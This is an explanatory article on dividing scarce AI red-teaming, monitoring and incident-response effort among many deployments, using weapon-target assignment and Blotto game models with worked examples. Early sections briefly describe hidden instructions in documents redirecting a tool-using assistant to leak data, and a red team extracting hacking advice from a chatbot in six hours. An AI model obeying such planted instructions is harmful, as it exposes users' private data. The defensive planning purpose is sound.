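# Allocating limited AI safety and security effort across many deployments

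## Deployments, safeguards and the allocation problem

Allocating AI safety and security effort means dividing a limited amount of protective work among many AI systems in use. The people who do this work try to break systems before someone hostile does, monitor them while they run, and repair them after a failure. Some check on the public's behalf that companies have done these things. There are far fewer of these people than there are systems, so an hour a reviewer spends on a hospital's assistant can't be spent on a bank's. Military planners and game theorists have long studied similar problems, in which the limited resource is missiles, troops or patrols, and AI risk research has begun to borrow from them. For example, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) draws on the security games used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport.

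### One model, thousands of deployments

A deployment is an AI model in use in a particular product, organisation or task, with its own users, tools and possible harms. A model that answers customers on a shop's website and edits code inside a bank has two deployments, because different things can go wrong in each. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. One company can be both.

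*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads documents and uses tools for its owner. A document can carry hidden instructions meant to redirect the assistant, so a harmless request such as "summarise this" can expose the system to attack. The damage depends on the deployment. An assistant with permission to send email might leak private data, while the same model without that permission might produce only a bad summary.

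Developers sell access to a model over the internet, and each customer adds its own instructions, data and tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 11,900 customers each paying more than $100,000 a year by the end of October 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported from the company's stock market filing that its clients include every company in the Fortune 10 and the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500. Each of the 11,900 customers runs at least one deployment, and many surely run dozens. Even if they were spread evenly over a handful of Anthropic's models, each model would have thousands of deployments.

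Protection can therefore act at two levels. A shared safeguard, usually safety training of the common model, acts on many deployments at once. A local safeguard acts on only one, such as a limit on what the bank's coding tool may delete, or a nurse who reads each answer before a patient does. Sharing a model also allows a common failure, in which one weakness or event defeats protection in many deployments at once.

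### The scarce work

Four kinds of protective work matter here, and "effort" can mean any of them, counted in staff hours, computing power or money.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Because deployments keep running after these exercises end, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that applications also need continuous monitoring. It describes red-teaming as episodic and limited to the threats that its planners foresaw. In monitoring, software or a person reads what a system does and flags whatever looks wrong. This uses computing power for every action watched and reviewer time for every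 flag raised. Incident response begins after something has failed, when responders cut off access, look for the cause and repair it.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has had the power to inspect the most advanced models. It can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to the models, and companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit with these powers had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Other counts are slightly higher. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a Commission reply to parliament that puts more than 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff in its AI safety unit, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September.

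The American counterpart has a small budget for its duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among these voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British equivalent gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

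The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government bodies of its kind, has more than 100 technical staff. Its director, Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hiring more red-teamers with that money will take time, though. Staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them left multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

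According to the same report, the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Spending six hours on just one deployment at each of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers would take a team some 71,000 hours, or more than 35 years of ordinary working weeks. A thorough test would take much longer, since six hours was the time needed to find one way in. Automated attacks speed up the search, but they can produce more findings than a team can repair at once. Beaumont mentions a single exercise on AI agents that turned up 62,000 vulnerabilities, and somebody has to decide which of those to repair first.

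### Notation and a small example

The defender, meaning whoever decides where effort goes, has a total budget of B units of effort to divide among numbered deployments. A unit might be a week of red-teaming or a month of a reviewer's time. Deployment i receives xᵢ units, and the xᵢ cannot add up to more than B. The chance that deployment i fails during the period in question is pᵢ(xᵢ), and the loss if it fails is vᵢ.

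The models are easier to compare on one small case. A defender has four units of effort (B = 4) to divide among a medical assistant (loss 10 if it fails), a coding agent (loss 6) and a shopping chatbot (loss 2). A deployment that receives no effort is certain to fail, and each unit it receives halves its chance of failure, so deployment i fails with probability pᵢ(xᵢ) = 2^(−xᵢ) when it receives xᵢ units. The table shows each loss multiplied by the chance that it happens.

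| Deployment | Loss vᵢ | No effort | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Coding agent | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Shopping chatbot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

All these numbers are illustrative. The assumption that every deployment starts out certain to fail is plainly too pessimistic and serves only to keep the arithmetic short. If every deployment started with a one-in-five chance of failure instead, each entry from "No effort" onwards would shrink to a fifth of its value, and any two ways of placing the effort would still compare the same way.

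The halving is also a guess, but it has some theoretical support. In Majumdar and Chavan's model of testing, each round has at least a fixed chance ε of finding a particular flaw that is still open. If the defender repairs every flaw found and the repairs hold, the chance that the flaw survives t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. When ε is one half, this upper limit halves with each round. Either condition can fail. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a repair that blocks one malicious prompt may let its paraphrases through, and that later training can undo protection that once worked.

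### Expected loss and marginal return

Expected loss is the loss from a failure multiplied by its probability, summed over all deployments: L = Σ vᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ). A one-in-two chance of losing 10 adds 5 to the expected loss. In the example, a defender who does nothing faces an expected loss of 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. Putting all four units on the medical assistant reduces this to 0.625 + 6 + 2 = 8.625. The residual loss is the expected loss that remains after the defender has assigned the effort.

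Marginal return is the reduction in expected loss from one more unit of effort on a deployment. The first unit on the medical assistant reduces expected loss by 5 and the second by 2.5, because each unit halves the chance of a loss and the second starts from a smaller chance. There are fifteen ways to divide four whole units among three deployments, few enough to check by hand. Nobody can check every division across thousands of deployments, so a rule is needed.

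The formula multiplies vᵢ by pᵢ, so a frequent small failure can count as much as a rare large one. Kim and colleagues say that coding tasks may go wrong more often with fairly minor consequences, while failures in medical tasks may be rarer but far more harmful. The example gives all three deployments the same starting chance and varies only the losses.

The values vᵢ depend on two judgements. Someone has to decide how a harmful dose compares with a deleted database before entering 10 and 6 in the same column. Using expected loss also means treating a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 as equally bad, which many people responsible for a hospital would not accept. Kim and colleagues want to allocate reviewers according to rare, extreme harm rather than average error, and they regard setting the values accordingly as a central unsolved difficulty.

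### When someone chooses where to strike

So far, the chance of failure has depended only on effort. If a person picks the target, the chance also depends on that person's choice, and the problem becomes a game in the mathematical sense, with two or more players, a set of possible strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies.

In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. For example, the game is zero-sum if an attacker values the failure of the medical assistant at 10 and the defender loses 10 when it fails. This assumption makes the mathematics much simpler, but it fits a saboteur better than a thief, because a thief may sell patient records for a small fraction of the harm to the hospital.

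A mixed strategy is a plan for choosing among allocations at random with set probabilities. For example, a reviewer might toss a coin each morning to decide whether to inspect the medical assistant or the coding agent. Coverage is the probability that a deployment has an inspector or guard when it is attacked. In this example, the medical assistant and the coding agent each have a coverage of one half, and the shopping chatbot has a coverage of zero.

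An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, suppose a guard and a burglar each choose between two identical doors. If both choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by switching strategies while the other keeps tossing, so the two coin tosses form an equilibrium. Always standing at the left door can't be part of an equilibrium, because the burglar would go right and the guard would then gain by moving.

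### What decides which model fits

Threats differ in whether they react to the defence. A hazard is a source of harm whose likelihood does not depend on where the defender places effort. For example, an outdated dosage table in the medical assistant will mislead nurses just as often whether or not a reviewer is busy with the coding agent. Strategic attackers choose where to strike based on the defence they observe or expect, so extra guards on the coding agent may send them to the medical assistant. Many deployments face both hazards and attackers. In Kim and colleagues' framework, the adversary can represent either a real attacker or uncertainty about where failures will occur. Treating uncertainty as an adversary is cautious, but hazards do not shift to the least guarded deployment, and preparing as though they did uses up effort.

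If the adversary does react, it matters how much of the defence they can see. Anyone with an account can learn by trial which requests a filter stops, but it is much harder to learn which conversations a reviewer has read.

Deployments may fail independently or together. Suppose each of the three deployments has a one-in-two chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail at once is one in eight. If they all depend on a single flaw in a common model, it is one in two. The expected loss is 9 in both cases, so the sum above does not reflect this difference, which would matter to a team of responders. A common flaw also means that one repair may protect all three deployments, whereas the example assumes that a unit of effort helps only the deployment that receives it.

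A real defender has to estimate the failure rates pᵢ, which the example gives in a table. The estimates can come from tests or past incidents, but tests draw on the same budget as repairs, and recorded AI incidents cluster in a few firms.

Majumdar and Chavan treat discovery before a compromise and repair after it as separate investments. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. Whether effort can wait until an incident therefore depends on the harm done before the repair. A shop can refund customers whom its chatbot misinformed about a price, so an hour's delay does little damage, but a patient may take the wrong dose before the system is repaired.

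The example also gives one party control of all four units. In practice, the developer, the deployers and the regulators each control part of the budget and bear a different share of the loss. A hospital that pays for its own reviewers has no say over the developer's red team, and neither the hospital nor the developer can call in an EU inspector.

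## Weapon-target assignment for hazards that do not react

The simplest allocation models have one decision-maker, the defender. Merrill Flood proposed such a model at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a 1959 letter in *Operations Research*. In this model, the defender divides weapons among targets of different value, and any shot may miss. Manne (1958) showed in *A Target-Assignment Problem* that linear programming, a method for problems in which the effects of each choice add up, would usually come close to the best answer. Researchers now call the problem weapon-target assignment.

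Weapon-target assignment assumes that the targets cannot respond to the plan. Hazards meet this condition by definition. Missile defence roughly meets it, since a ballistic missile in flight keeps its course wherever the defender aims the interceptors.

### The model

Suppose the defender has Wᵢ weapons of type i. Target j has value vⱼ, and one weapon of type i destroys it with probability pᵢⱼ, so the target survives that weapon with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. If the defender sends xᵢⱼ weapons of each type and every shot hits or misses independently, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances, written Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ). The defender chooses whole numbers xᵢⱼ to

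minimise Σⱼ vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ), subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every type i.

The condition at the end is the supply limit: nobody can use more weapons of a type than exist.

For AI, a weapon is a unit of effort, such as a week of a particular red-teamer's time. A target is a failure that the work might prevent, either one failure mode (a specific way of going wrong) or the failure of a whole deployment. The value vⱼ is the loss from that failure, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one unit of work prevents it. In the earlier formula, pᵢ(xᵢ) was instead the chance of failure despite the work. The sum is the residual loss. If a deployment might survive without any work, vⱼ is the loss multiplied by its chance of failing in that case.

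The same mathematics applies to problems that don't involve weapons. *The weapon-target assignment problem* (Kline, Ahner and Hill, 2019), a survey of the field, cites an application to media allocation and a mathematical model of cancer therapy. If there is only one type of effort and it succeeds half the time, the formula reduces to the small example of the medical assistant, the coding agent and the shopping chatbot.

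### Valuing failures or valuing deployments

Missile planners can attach the values to the incoming missiles or to the places they threaten. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, call these the target-based and asset-based versions. The formula above is target-based, and every missile shot down counts for something. In the asset-based version a city counts as saved only if it survives every missile aimed at it. If asset k has value wₖ, and threat j destroys it with probability πⱼ unless somebody stops the threat, the defender maximises

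Σₖ wₖ Πⱼ (1 − πⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)),

where the outer product runs over the threats aimed at asset k.

The two versions can give very different advice about the same AI system. The medical assistant might have two flaws, an outdated dosage table and a tendency to confuse drugs with similar names. If each flaw harms different patients, repairing one helps even if the other remains, and the target-based version fits. If instead either flaw alone would lead the hospital to withdraw the assistant, at the full loss of 10, the advice changes. Each unit of work on a flaw halves the chance that it survives. A single unit saves nothing, because the other flaw would still cause the withdrawal. Two units, one on each flaw, have a one-in-four chance of removing both, which saves 2.5. In the original example, where the assistant had only one way to fail, two units saved 7.5.

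The asset-based version also needs more information. In *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications*, Asadi Ghanbari, Mohammadnia and colleagues point out that the planner must know which threat is heading for which asset, and they recommend the target-based version when the planner is unsure. An AI developer is often unsure. It may know that its model confuses drug names without knowing which of its customers run a pharmacy, but it can still put a rough value on the flaw itself.

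### The greedy rule

In the example, each deployment has one way to fail and the four units of effort are interchangeable. The table gives the marginal return on each unit.

| Deployment | 1st unit | 2nd unit | 3rd unit | 4th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Shopping chatbot | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The greedy rule places each unit where it reduces expected loss the most. The first unit goes to the medical assistant (saving 5), the second to the coding agent (3), the third to the medical assistant (2.5) and the fourth to the coding agent (1.5). The third deployment gets none. Together the four units save 12 of the original 18, leaving an expected loss of 6.

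Sharing effort in proportion to the losses, as a manager might prefer, gives every deployment some effort but leads to a higher total expected loss. The proportional shares are 2.2 units for the assistant, 1.3 for the coding agent and 0.4 for the chatbot, or 2, 1 and 1 in whole units. The expected loss is then 2.5 + 3 + 1 = 6.5.

The chatbot gets no effort because its first unit would save 1, and the defender would have to take that unit from the coding agent, where it saves 1.5. The chatbot is still certain to fail, and its loss of 2 is a third of the remaining loss. The decision to leave it unprotected depends on the budget and the estimated losses. A fifth unit would go to the assistant (saving 1.25) and a sixth to the chatbot (saving 1). If the loss from the chatbot's failure were more than 3, its first unit would save more than 1.5 and would replace the coding agent's second. A defender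 who plans to leave a deployment with nothing should therefore check whether its loss could plausibly be large enough to change the allocation.

denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), in *On Optimum Target Assignments*, gave an algorithm of this kind for targets with different values. Later writers call it the maximum marginal return algorithm. Hosein and Athans generalised an existing proof that it finds the best possible split whenever the units are interchangeable and each further unit on a target saves no more than the one before.

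Any split of four units saves the sum of four entries in the table, so no split can save more than the sum of the four largest, 5 + 3 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 12. A deployment can receive a second unit only if it already has a first. The entries shrink from left to right, so the first unit's entry in a row is always larger than the second's, and the four largest entries always form a possible plan.

The rule is also easy to apply. Extra budget never takes effort away from a deployment, so a manager can work down one ranked list until the money runs out, without knowing the budget in advance. In Hosein and Athans' analysis, the number of computing steps grows with n + m log n, for n targets and m units. For 11,900 deployments (the number of Anthropic's large customers) and 10,000 units of effort, that is on the order of 150,000 steps, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

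### When the people are not interchangeable

Staff have specialities, and the greedy rule can then produce a very poor assignment. Suppose two people are available to cover the medical assistant (loss 10) and the coding agent (loss 6), and each can work on only one system. One is a generalist, who prevents either failure with probability 0.9. The other is a clinician, who prevents the medical failure with probability 0.8 but the coding failure with probability only 0.1.

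| Plan | Medical loss left | Coding loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the medical assistant | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Generalist on medical, clinician on code | 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Clinician on medical, generalist on code | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Both on the coding agent | 10 | 0.54 | 10.54 |

The greedy rule first assigns the generalist to the medical assistant, which gives the largest single saving, 9. The clinician can then save 0.8 by joining the generalist or 0.6 by working on the coding agent, so the rule has the clinician join. The total left is 6.2, more than twice the achievable 2.6. The mistake was to assign the one person who understands code to a task that the clinician could do almost as well. Kline (2017), in *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, derives a warning sign for this mistake in the two-by-two case: the greedy choice's lead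 on the valuable target is smaller than the lead it gives up on the other target. Here the generalist's lead over the clinician is 1 on the medical assistant and 4.8 on the coding agent.

The amount saved is submodular, which means that an extra unit of effort adds less, or at least no more, when more effort is already in place. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) recounts a 1978 result that the greedy rule then achieves at least half of the best possible value under a broad class of limits, including one assignment per specialist. Zhou and Tokekar rely on the same guarantee to form teams of sensors in *Sensor Assignment Algorithms to Improve Observability While Tracking Targets*. The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the only limit is the number of items chosen from a single list.

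Suppose the medical failure would cause a loss of 10 and the other failure a loss of 9.9. The generalist is certain to prevent either one, while the clinician is certain to prevent the medical failure but cannot prevent the other. The greedy rule sends the generalist to the medical assistant and saves 10, while the best plan saves 19.9, so this is nearly the worst case for the rule. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* reports that in practice the rule does far better than its guarantee and sometimes comes close to the optimum.

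However, the guarantee may offer a safety team limited reassurance, because it covers the loss prevented and does not directly limit the loss that remains. In the table above, the greedy plan prevents 9.8 out of a possible 13.4, or 73%, well above the guaranteed half, but the hospital and the bank still face an expected loss 2.4 times as large as necessary.

### How hard the exact answer is to find

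With specialists, the sure way to find the best plan is to compare every plan, but the number of plans grows very quickly. Twenty people can each take one of twenty deployments in 20^20 ways, or about 10^26. A computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years. Hosein and Athans report that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in a large class whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a method for that class that is sure to run in a manageable time as the problems grow. The proof is about the worst cases, however, and doesn't show how hard a typical case is.

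Most exact methods start from a reformulation that Manne credited to George Dantzig. Taking logarithms turns the product of survival chances into a sum. With logarithms to base 2, each assignment contributes a fixed number of halvings of the loss, equal to −log₂(1 − pᵢⱼ). In the example with specialists, the generalist contributes 3.3 halvings on either deployment, while the clinician contributes 2.3 on the medical assistant and 0.15 on the coding agent. The curve that converts total halvings back into a loss is smooth enough to approximate with a few straight lines.

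Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, combined such approximations with a search method called branch and bound. The method fixes one assignment at a time and calculates the lowest loss that any completion of the partial plan could reach. If that loss is higher than the loss from the best complete plan found so far, the method discards every completion of the partial plan. Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no earlier exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Theirs solved a case with 80 of each in 58,477 seconds, a little over 16 hours. A quicker method, which isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, came within 0.0003% of it in 0.16 seconds.

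The newest exact methods choose among teams instead of individual assignments. A team is a set of people for one deployment, and its residual loss is a known number, so the objective no longer contains a product. The task is to pick one team per deployment without using anyone twice. Because there are far too many possible teams to list, Lu and Chen (2021), in *A new exact algorithm for the Weapon-Target Assignment problem*, enumerate them selectively. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, start with a small set of teams and add another only if it could lower the total loss. They report solving problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, compared three of these approaches on a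 test set named after Ahuja. With a good starting point, all three solved the case with 80 weapons and 80 targets in under a tenth of a second, and Bertsimas and Paskov's took 0.017 seconds. Faster processors explain only a small part of the improvement since 2003.

AI defenders have far fewer people than deployments, which makes their problem easier still. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues could already solve a case with 80 weapons and 160 targets in 0.06 seconds. They later observed, in a passage that Kline quotes, that when there are fewer weapons than targets, the best plan assigns at most one weapon to most targets. This does not justify a policy of one reviewer per deployment. Kline gives a counterexample with targets worth 100, 25 and 25 and two weapons that each succeed with probability 0.6. The first weapon cuts the large target's expected value from 100 to 40. The second would save another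 24 on that target but only 15 on either small one, so both should go to the large target. In general, if each unit succeeds with probability p, a second unit on the larger of two losses beats a first unit on the smaller when the larger is more than 1/(1 − p) times the smaller. Few pairs of targets met this condition in the tests by Ahuja and colleagues, who drew target values at random from 25 to 100 and success chances from 0.6 to 0.9, but the losses from a hospital's assistant and a shop's chatbot could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

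The main obstacle for an AI defender who wants to use this model is now estimating its inputs rather than computing the plan. Hosein and Athans varied their inputs one at a time and found that the best plan and its value were quite sensitive to the chance that an interceptor succeeds, while the chance that a surviving missile destroys its asset hardly affected the plan. If this carries over, a developer should put more work into measuring how much a week of red-teaming achieves than into refining its estimate of how often an unrepaired flaw does harm, though few developers can have good figures for either.

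### Effort in hours instead of whole units

A manager can divide reviewer hours finely, and calculus then gives a compact rule. With one type of effort, i can number the deployments again. Let hᵢ be deployment i's hazard rate, the chance that it fails during the period if nobody works on it, and let kᵢ be its responsiveness, the speed at which effort reduces that chance. The expected loss is

L = Σᵢ hᵢ vᵢ exp(−kᵢ xᵢ), with Σᵢ xᵢ = B and no xᵢ below zero.

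A halving for each unit corresponds to kᵢ = ln 2, about 0.69. The marginal return on a little more effort is the rate at which deployment i's loss falls, hᵢ kᵢ vᵢ exp(−kᵢ xᵢ). Suppose that two deployments both receive effort and that an extra hour saves more on the first than on the second. Moving an hour from the second to the first lowers the total loss, so the plan was not the best one. At the best plan, therefore, every deployment that receives effort has the same marginal return, usually written λ:

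hᵢ kᵢ vᵢ exp(−kᵢ xᵢ) = λ wherever xᵢ is above zero.

A deployment gets no hours if its first hour would return no more than λ, that is, if hᵢ kᵢ vᵢ ≤ λ. For the others, rearranging gives xᵢ = (1/kᵢ) ln(hᵢ kᵢ vᵢ / λ). The defender guesses λ and adds up the resulting hours, then raises λ if they exceed the budget and lowers it if some are left over. Pytlak and colleagues describe the same search, with an upper limit on each assignment, as the first step of Bertsimas and Paskov's method. Such multipliers have been used for almost as long as the problem has existed. *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels* applied one to weapons that each have only a small effect.

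In the running example, hᵢ is 1 and kᵢ is ln 2 everywhere, so equal marginal returns mean equal residual losses. The best plan gives the medical assistant 2.35 units, the coding agent 1.62 and the chatbot 0.03, which leaves a loss of about 1.96 at each. The total loss is 5.87, slightly less than the minimum of 6 when units can't be split. If a unit is a forty-hour week, the chatbot gets a little over an hour. With a budget below 3.9 units, the chatbot would get nothing.

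The optimal effort for a deployment rises with the logarithm of the potential loss. If each unit of effort halves the risk, a deployment with twice the loss of another gets one more unit, and one with a thousand times the loss gets about ten more. Proportional sharing would give it a thousand times as much effort, most of which would achieve almost nothing.

Many organisations rank risks by likelihood times harm, hᵢvᵢ, and work on the top of the list. The rule also accounts for responsiveness, kᵢ, and ranks the first unit of work by hᵢkᵢvᵢ, so a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce can rank below a modest one that is easy to fix. If a unit of work removed only a tenth of the medical assistant's risk, the first unit would reduce expected harm by 1, no more than it would for the chatbot, and the coding agent would come first.

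But the more responsive deployment does not always get more effort. Suppose two deployments are each certain to fail without any effort, at a loss of 10. Each unit of effort halves the risk in the first and cuts it to a quarter in the second. The best allocation gives a budget of up to half a unit entirely to the second. It splits two units equally, but with four units it gives 2.33 to the first and 1.67 to the second, because the second's risk is already low by then.

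### When units of effort overlap

Multiplying the survival chances assumes that every unit has an independent chance of success. This is doubtful for a red team that repeats its own methods. If the team missed a flaw in its first week because it doesn't speak the language in which the flaw appears, it will miss the flaw in the second week too.

As an extreme case, suppose that each deployment has one flaw, with an even chance that it is of a kind the red team knows how to find. The team finds every such flaw in its first week and never finds the others. One week still halves the chance of failure, as in the table of marginal returns, but a second week achieves nothing. The greedy plan of 2, 2, 0 now leaves 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 instead of the 6 that the defender expected. One week on each deployment would leave 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 and use one week fewer. The chatbot, which received no time under the independence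 assumption, should now receive one week, the same as the medical assistant.

Real teams presumably fall somewhere between these cases. The defender can check by recording what a team finds in its second and third weeks of testing. A fall in new findings may mean that few flaws remain, or only that this team has run out of ideas. Sending a team with different methods is one way to tell, and it also makes the second week's chance of finding a flaw depend less on the first week's result. Independence between deployments is a separate assumption, which fails when they share a model.

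### When protection works only above a threshold

Diminishing returns can fail in the other direction, when a little effort achieves almost nothing and a lot achieves a great deal. The asset-based model produces this without any special assumption. Hosein and Athans plot the case of an asset facing ten missiles, where each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time and each missile that gets through destroys the asset 90% of the time. By their formula, the asset's chance of survival is 14% with ten interceptors, 69% with twenty and 93% with thirty, so the second ten add about four times as much as the first.

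Setting up a monitoring tool is similar. The tool catches nothing until engineers have connected it to the product and somebody has time to read its alerts. Suppose this takes three units for the medical assistant in the running example. One or two units leave its loss at 10, and the third reduces it to 1.25. A greedy defender looks one unit ahead, sees no return on the assistant, and allocates the four units as 0, 3, 1, for a total loss of 11.75. The best allocation is 3, 1, 0, for a total loss of 6.25.

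The ranked list also fails because adding a unit can change where the earlier ones should go. With two units, the best plan puts both on the coding agent and leaves the most valuable deployment with none. With three, it puts all of them on the medical assistant. A manager who got one extra reviewer halfway through the year would have to pull the other two off work they had begun. Hosein and Athans found a comparable jump in a case with ten equally valuable assets and two interceptors for every missile. The plan defended all ten assets when twelve missiles threatened each one, but with thirteen missiles each, it defended seven and left three with no interceptors.

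The remedy is to judge a threshold by its average return. Three units on the medical assistant save 8.75, so the defender values each at 2.92 and applies the greedy rule. The coding agent gets the first unit, which is worth 3, and the medical assistant gets the next three, giving an allocation of 3, 1, 0. The method may run out of budget partway through a threshold, but this can happen to at most one asset, so the possible error stays about the same size however many assets there are. With only two units, it would put one on the coding agent and the other on a monitoring tool that the budget can't finish. The defender must notice this and move the second unit to the coding agent.

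## Blotto games for attackers who spread their effort

The greedy plan for hazards left the shopping chatbot unprotected, and an attacker who guesses this can exploit it. The Colonel Blotto game models this situation as a defender and an attacker who each divide a limited amount of effort among the same targets.

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the Blotto game in 1921. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), Gross and Wagner gave it its present name in a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force. Military strategists studied it in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers now also apply it to election campaigns, advertising and computer security.

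The defender has X units of effort and the attacker has Y. Each side divides its units among n deployments without seeing the other's allocation. The defender loses vᵢ if the attacker puts more effort into deployment i than the defender does, and loses nothing there if the attacker puts in less. Ties go to the defender in the examples below. Both sides know X, Y and every vᵢ, and unspent effort is worth nothing to either.

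### Why a fixed plan is easy to exploit

Suppose a developer has ten equally important deployments and 20 units of effort, and an attacker has 10 units. If the developer always puts two units on each deployment, the attacker can win four by putting slightly more than two on each of them. No other fixed plan does better. To hold the attacker to three wins, the developer would need to put at least 10 units in total on the four least protected deployments. At least one of those four would then have 2.5 units or more, and so would each of the other six, so the plan would take at least 25 units, more than the developer has.

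An attacker can work out a fixed plan from a few failed and successful attempts, without ever seeing it. A fixed attack is no safer, since the developer would soon move effort to the four deployments that kept losing. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) explain in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* that, with equal deployments, no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium unless the stronger side can match the weaker side's whole budget at every deployment at once. In this example that would take 100 units.

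### Roberson's solution for equal deployments

Both sides therefore have to randomise. Borel and Ville found an equilibrium in 1938 for three equal contests and equal budgets, and Gross and Wagner extended it to any number of contests. With unequal budgets, the game remained unsolved for three or more contests until Roberson (2006) worked out the equilibrium in *The Colonel Blotto game*.

Let S be the stronger side's budget and W the weaker side's. The main result covers three or more equal contests and budget ratios in the range 2/n < W/S ≤ 1. (Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, excluded the lower endpoint, which the original paper had included.) In equilibrium:

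- The stronger side gives each contest an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2S/n.
- The weaker side leaves each contest empty with probability 1 − W/S, and otherwise draws from the same range.
- On average the weaker side wins a share W/(2S) of the contests, and the stronger side wins the rest.

The developer with 20 units should therefore give each deployment a random amount between zero and four. The attacker leaves each deployment alone half the time and wins 2.5 of the ten on average, down from four against the best fixed plan. Each unit the attacker adds at a deployment raises the chance of winning there by 25 percentage points, up to four units, so ten units win at most 2.5 deployments on average, however the attacker places them.

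The developer's random amounts must also add up to exactly 20. The developer can put the deployments in pairs, draw a number uniformly between zero and four for one member of each pair, and give the other member the rest of the pair's four units. Each amount is then uniform between zero and four, and five pairs always use 20 units. Knowing about the pairs doesn't help the attacker, because the average total loss is the sum of the average losses at each deployment, and each of those depends only on how the effort varies there.

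The condition on the budgets is mild when there are many deployments. With 11,900 equal deployments, it holds for any attacker whose budget is between about one six-thousandth of the defender's and the same size as the defender's.

### Budgets that hold only on average

The game is much harder to solve when losses differ between deployments. The General Lotto game avoids most of this difficulty by letting a side exceed its budget on some occasions, as long as its average effort stays within the budget. For example, a safety team might average four reviewers over the year but borrow staff in some weeks and lend them out in others. Each side can then choose its effort at each deployment separately, because the amounts don't have to add up to the budget every time.

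*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) gives the equilibrium for unequal losses and budgets. If the losses vᵢ add up to V, the stronger side, with budget S, draws its effort at deployment i uniformly between 0 and 2Svᵢ/V. The weaker side, with budget W, again puts no effort into a given deployment with probability 1 − W/S and otherwise draws from the same range.

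The table applies this to the running example, with four units for the defender and two for the attacker.

| Deployment | Loss if it fails | Defender's average effort | Defender's highest effort | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | 10 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 2.5 |
| Coding agent | 6 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| Shopping chatbot | 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

The attacker ignores each deployment half the time. When it does attack, both sides draw their effort levels from the same range and each wins half the time, so the attacker takes each deployment with probability one quarter. The expected loss is 4.5 out of 18.

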